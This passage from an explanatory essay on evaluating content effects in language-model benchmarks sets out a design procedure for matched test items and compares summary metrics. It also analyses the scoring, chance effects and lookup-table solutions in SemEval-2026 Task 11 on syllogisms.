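These percentages measure how well the search worked, not how many matching items a collection contains. A collection with 50 Python items and one with 5,000 could both fill a short list of results. The tool may also work less well for some programming languages, although a plain keyword search showed the same trends. Still, a high programming score on these benchmarks is probably weak evidence that a model writes good Go code.

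Diddee and colleagues also compared how eight models ranked on established tests and on items that the tool found for the same topics. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice quiz about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on related items from HellaSwag, the passage-continuation test. The broad topic was the same in both sets, so it can't explain the change in ranking. The researchers point to differences in format, scoring and the skills required. An evaluator who compared city questions from one benchmark with chemical questions from another couldn't separate the effect of the topic from the effects of these other differences.

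### A design procedure

Developers can avoid that problem by matching the items when they write them. The procedure below combines the recommendations of Bean and colleagues with controls from the experiments on counting, logic and rewording. The example is a test for a wholesaler that wants a model to count entries in stock lists.

1. State the claim, and decide whether knowledge of the content belongs to the construct. The wholesaler's claim is that the model can count the entries in any of its stock lists. Product knowledge isn't part of that, so a gap between product types is a defect. If the model also had to notice when two names refer to the same product, some product knowledge would belong to the construct.
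2. List the content categories that the claim covers, and draw the tested ones at random. The wholesaler might have 60 product types and test eight. Developers who have no such list should name the categories they chose and limit the claim to those.
3. Write items with the same structure for every category. Each list of solvents needs a partner list of, say, hand tools, with the same number of entries, the same layout and about the same number of tokens. Somebody should check the answers too, because replacing the content of a question can easily damage it.
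4. Add nonsense and rewording controls. Invented product names remove familiar associations, but they also make the text stranger, so they aren't a neutral baseline. New phrasings of the question should appear with every category, to show whether the gap persists when the wording changes.
5. Fix the number of items, the main comparison and the treatment of refusals before testing any model. With 400 lists in each of eight categories and accuracy near 50%, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points.
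6. Keep some categories unpublished, and choose them at random. If the developers published the six easiest categories and hid the other two, models would do worse on the hidden ones even if nobody had trained on the published ones.
7. Report the score and margin of error for each category. Publish the individual answers for the open categories, so that other people can calculate different summaries.

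### Which summary favors which model

Readers will usually want a single number as well, and which number is reported can determine which model looks better. Suppose two models take a counting test with four categories of equal size (all figures are invented).

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 93% | 63% | A |
| People's names | 92% | 62% | A |
| Addresses | 91% | 92% | B |
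| Chemicals | 60% | 91% | B |
| Mean | 84% | 77% | A |
| Worst category | 60% | 62% | B |
| Semantic gap | 33 points | 30 points | B |
| Variance across categories | 192.5 | 210.5 | A |

The mean suits a user who has equal numbers of all four kinds of list, but other users need different weights. If 70% of a company's lists contained chemicals and each of the other three kinds made up 10%, model A would average about 70% and model B about 85%.

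The score on the worst category suits a user who can't predict what the lists will contain and can't tolerate a failure on any of them. B scores higher on this measure, but only by two points, a difference that chance could easily produce even with 400 lists in each category.

The semantic gap, which Ríos-García and colleagues introduced for their counting experiments, depends only on the highest and lowest scores. B does slightly better on this measure. The variance is the average squared distance of the four scores from the model's mean. A, which has one weak category, does better on variance than B, which has two.

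Neither the gap nor the variance depends on how accurate a model is overall. A model that got 30% right in every category would have a gap and a variance of zero, and would beat both A and B on these measures. They are useful for describing how much content affects a model, but a bad basis for choosing one. (Counting only the matched sets that a model gets entirely right doesn't solve the problem, since such consistency measures mostly reflect accuracy.)

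All four summaries also leave out the fact most useful to the company with the chemicals, which is that B beats A by 31 points on the company's main kind of list. The four category scores fit in one row of a table, so there is little reason not to report them.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

The 2026 SemEval competition on syllogisms went further than most benchmarks by making its ranking depend directly on the content effect. It asked participants to build systems that judge validity regardless of plausibility. In one invalid argument from the training set, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal.

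The training set for SemEval-2026 Task 11 contains 960 arguments in English. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, counted 240 that are valid and plausible, 240 valid and implausible, 234 invalid and plausible, and 246 invalid and implausible. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also mention a pilot set of 80 arguments and an English test set of 191.

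Two of the competition's four subtasks added irrelevant premises, so systems had to pick out the relevant premises as well as judge validity. In the table, the number of entries comes from *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, and the leaderboard results come from *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026).

| Subtask | Entries | Highest score | Entries that scored 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
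| Validity, English | 35 | 100 | At least 9 |
| Validity and relevant premises, English | 14 | 100 | 2 |
| Validity, 12 languages | 13 | 100 | 3 |
| Validity and relevant premises, 12 languages | 15 | 97.2 | 0 |

In the last subtask, the entry in second place scored only 49.5.

Translation sometimes changed the structure of an argument. Muhamad and colleagues found a French item that used "chien" for both "dog" and "canine". The premise that every dog is a canine became "every dog is a dog", which left the argument with two terms instead of three.

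### How the organizers define the content effect

Let VP, VI, IP and II be a system's accuracy on arguments that are valid and plausible, valid and implausible, invalid and plausible, and invalid and implausible. SemEval's total content effect is the average of two parts:

- Intra-plausibility: (|VP − IP| + |VI − II|) / 2
- Cross-plausibility: (|VP − VI| + |IP − II|) / 2

The intra-plausibility part compares valid and invalid arguments that are equally plausible. The organizers describe it as a measure of bias toward one answer. The cross-plausibility part compares plausible and implausible arguments that are equally valid.

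Participants' papers don't all describe the measure this way. Abi Akl and colleagues mention only the difference between plausible and implausible arguments, with valid and invalid ones combined. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* gives the correct total but swaps the names of the two parts. Before the competition, Valentino and colleagues had used yet another version in their steering study, in which the cross-plausibility part ignored validity. The choice of definition makes a large difference for two very simple programs:

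| Program | SemEval | Steering study | Plausible against implausible only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes only by plausibility | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Calls every argument valid | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Of the three definitions, only SemEval's distinguishes the two programs. The simplest definition would not detect even a program that relied entirely on plausibility, because it would get half of the plausible arguments and half of the implausible ones right.

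However, SemEval's definition still counts a bias toward one answer as a content effect, as the steering study's did. This happened with one version of Akinfaderin and Diallo's system, in which a language model converted each argument into formal logic and a solver checked it. Errors in the conversion usually made valid arguments look invalid, so this version got about 98% of the invalid arguments right but only 52% of the valid ones. Plausibility hardly affected accuracy, which was 50.5% on valid plausible arguments and 53.9% on valid implausible ones, and 98.0% on invalid plausible arguments and 97.2% on invalid implausible ones. Belief bias, calculated as in the earlier experiments on logic, was about −2 points, but the reported content effect was 26.3.

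### The combined score

SemEval's page announced a ranking by accuracy divided by total content effect, a ratio that has no value when the effect is zero. The published scores follow a different formula:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Accuracy is a percentage, and the content effect is in percentage points. For example, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on arguments in which abstract placeholders replaced some of the real terms. The trained model had an accuracy of 96.34% and a content effect of 2.15, so its score was 96.34 / (1 + ln 3.15), or 44.9.

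The penalty is steepest near zero. At 95% accuracy, the scores are:

| Content effect | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 95.0 |
| 0.5 | 67.6 |
| 1 | 56.1 |
| 2 | 45.3 |
| 5 | 34.0 |
| 10 | 28.0 |

Increasing the content effect from 0 to 1 percentage point lowers the score by 39 points, while increasing it from 5 to 10 lowers the score by only 6. The initial drop is this steep because the formula measures the effect in percentage points. If it used fractions, so that one percentage point was 0.01, a one-point effect would lower the score only from 95 to about 94.

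On the English test, a single wrong answer produces a total content effect of about 1.06. Each of the four groups has 47 or 48 arguments, so one error lowers its group's accuracy by about 2.1 points, and that group appears in two of the four differences. Two leaderboard entries made one error in 191 (99.48% accuracy) and scored 57.68. Another entry made four errors (97.91% accuracy) but scored 95.81, 38 points higher, because its content effect was only 0.02, which is what one error in each group would produce.

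As with the semantic gap, chance alone produces a measured content effect in an unbiased system. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* gives an approximate formula for the expected amount:

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

Here a is the accuracy as a fraction and N is the number of arguments in each group. At 95% accuracy with 48 arguments per group, the expected effect is 3.5 points, which would reduce the score to about 38. The system from Li and colleagues had a smaller effect than the 3.1 points expected at its accuracy, so its result is not evidence of bias. Its score was still less than half its accuracy. In simulations of the English subtask, only four entries had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased system would show.

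Researchers have also drawn conclusions from differences that are probably due to chance. Akinfaderin and Diallo reported that adding the solver as a tiebreaker between language models reduced the content effect by 16%, from 3.39 to 2.85, but unbiased systems with the same accuracy would be expected to show effects of about 4 points by chance. Shaikh and colleagues found that a penalty for bias during training lowered their score with irrelevant premises from 46.0 to 40.1, and suggested that such a penalty can degrade performance when used alone. But the accuracies in that comparison correspond to two and three errors in 190 arguments.

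In the multilingual subtask with irrelevant premises, the UFAL-CUNI system placed fourth and the system from Muhamad and colleagues placed fifth. The Muhamad system did better on both parts of the task, with an accuracy of 91.2% against 84.9% and a premise-selection score of 98.3 against 83.4. It ranked lower because its content effect was 2.2 points, compared with 1.4 for UFAL-CUNI. When the UFAL-CUNI team resampled its own system's answers, the 95% interval for the content effect ran from 1.8 to 12.0 points, so a difference of 0.8 points is no reason to prefer either system.

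Even with a larger test of 1,000 arguments, a single error would lower a perfect score by more than 15 points. It would be better to report accuracy and belief bias separately, each with a margin of error, and to treat systems as tied when the difference between them could be due to chance.

### What a perfect score measures

Some of the systems that scored 100 avoided the content effect by not using the language model for the logical step. This is possible because syllogisms have few forms. Each of the three statements is one of four types (all S are P, no S are P, some S are P, or some S are not P), and the term that links the premises can appear in four arrangements. That makes 4³ × 4, or 256 forms, of which 24 are valid under the competition's rules.

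Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form, with letters in place of the terms. Ordinary software then identified the type of each statement and the arrangement of the letters, and looked up the combination in a table of the 24 valid forms. For example, the argument that roses are flowers because both need water becomes "All A are B. All C are B. All C are A." This combination isn't in the table, so the software returns "invalid" without using any information about roses. Fu and colleagues used the same general approach.

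When Gemini 3 Flash judged the English arguments directly, its accuracy was 98.4% and its score was 45.7. With the lookup table, both were 100. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, so the scoring formula accounts for nearly all of the 54-point improvement in the score.

A perfect score is good evidence that the model and the software together can judge plain syllogisms without a content effect, which is enough for a user who needs plain syllogisms checked. But it is poor evidence about the language model's reasoning, because the model only translates sentences into a standard form.

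Content could still affect the translation. In Akinfaderin and Diallo's tiebreaker system, the solver overruled a correct majority of the language models 11 times. Each time, a faulty translation had made a valid argument look invalid, and eight of the 11 arguments were implausible. That may be a content effect, but it could also be chance.

To get a perfect score, a system must also interpret ambiguous sentences the way the answer key does. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" can mean that no flowers are plants, or only that some flowers aren't. The UFAL-CUNI team found that the key used the first reading, while its own system used the second. The team attributed six of the system's ten errors on the English test to differences in how to interpret the logic and four to clear mistakes.

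Organizers who want to measure reasoning in language models could rank unaided models separately from systems with added software. They could also include arguments that aren't in the table, such as "A or B; not A; so B", which had one of the largest content effects in the experiments on propositional logic.

### Cost, small subgroups and training to the test

Matched items and controls make a benchmark more expensive. The wholesaler's test uses eight product types and one set of invented names, each in two phrasings with 400 lists per phrasing. That makes 7,200 items, about half as many as in MMLU. A program can generate counting lists for almost nothing, but medical questions cost far more because physicians have to check every substitution.

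Developers with little money can test many categories with a few items each, then retest the highest- and lowest-scoring categories with new items to check that the first scores weren't due to chance. Bean and colleagues argue that a small, well-sampled test can be more valid than a larger one while using less compute. Where items already have subject labels, reporting results by subject takes almost no extra work.

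Dividing the results too finely is a more serious problem. The accuracies in SemEval's multilingual subtask on validity are multiples of 1/192, so the test probably had 192 arguments. That is an average of 16 per language, or four per combination of language, validity and plausibility. SemEval had planned to measure how the content effect varies across languages, but with groups of four, one wrong answer would change a language's content effect by 12.5 points.

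Adding categories also tends to lower the worst score by chance alone, just as it widens the semantic gap. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in each of 20 categories of 80 items, its lowest observed score would average about 72%. Developers can limit this problem by naming a few main comparisons in advance and treating the others as suggestions for further tests. Moving each category's score partway toward the overall average, known as partial pooling, also helps.

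Once a benchmark's categories are public, developers can train their models on them. For the English subtask, Shaikh and colleagues expanded the 960 training arguments to 23,524 by generating new ones from the 256 forms. Their penalty for bias imitated the competition's measure of the content effect. The same network scored 100 on this subtask without the penalty, so the generated arguments were apparently enough.

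The competition allowed this kind of training, but the resulting score supports a claim only about plain syllogisms. Hidden kinds of argument would reveal that limit, but hidden content categories wouldn't, because a network trained on every form of syllogism could do well on syllogisms about any subject. In a counting test, however, if a developer trained a model on thousands of lists of solvents and hand tools, hidden product types could reveal that the improvement didn't extend to other products.

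A comparison with only a few hidden categories is imprecise. If true accuracy varies between categories with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for six published categories will typically differ from the average for two hidden ones by about 8 points (10 × √(1/6 + 1/2)), even if nobody has trained on the published ones. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by testing a model that came out before the benchmark. If the older model does 3 points worse on the hidden categories and a newer one does 20 points worse, the newer model's drop is probably not due only to the hidden categories being harder. Testing a closed model through its developer's service sends the developer the hidden items, so evaluators should regularly replace them with newly drawn categories.
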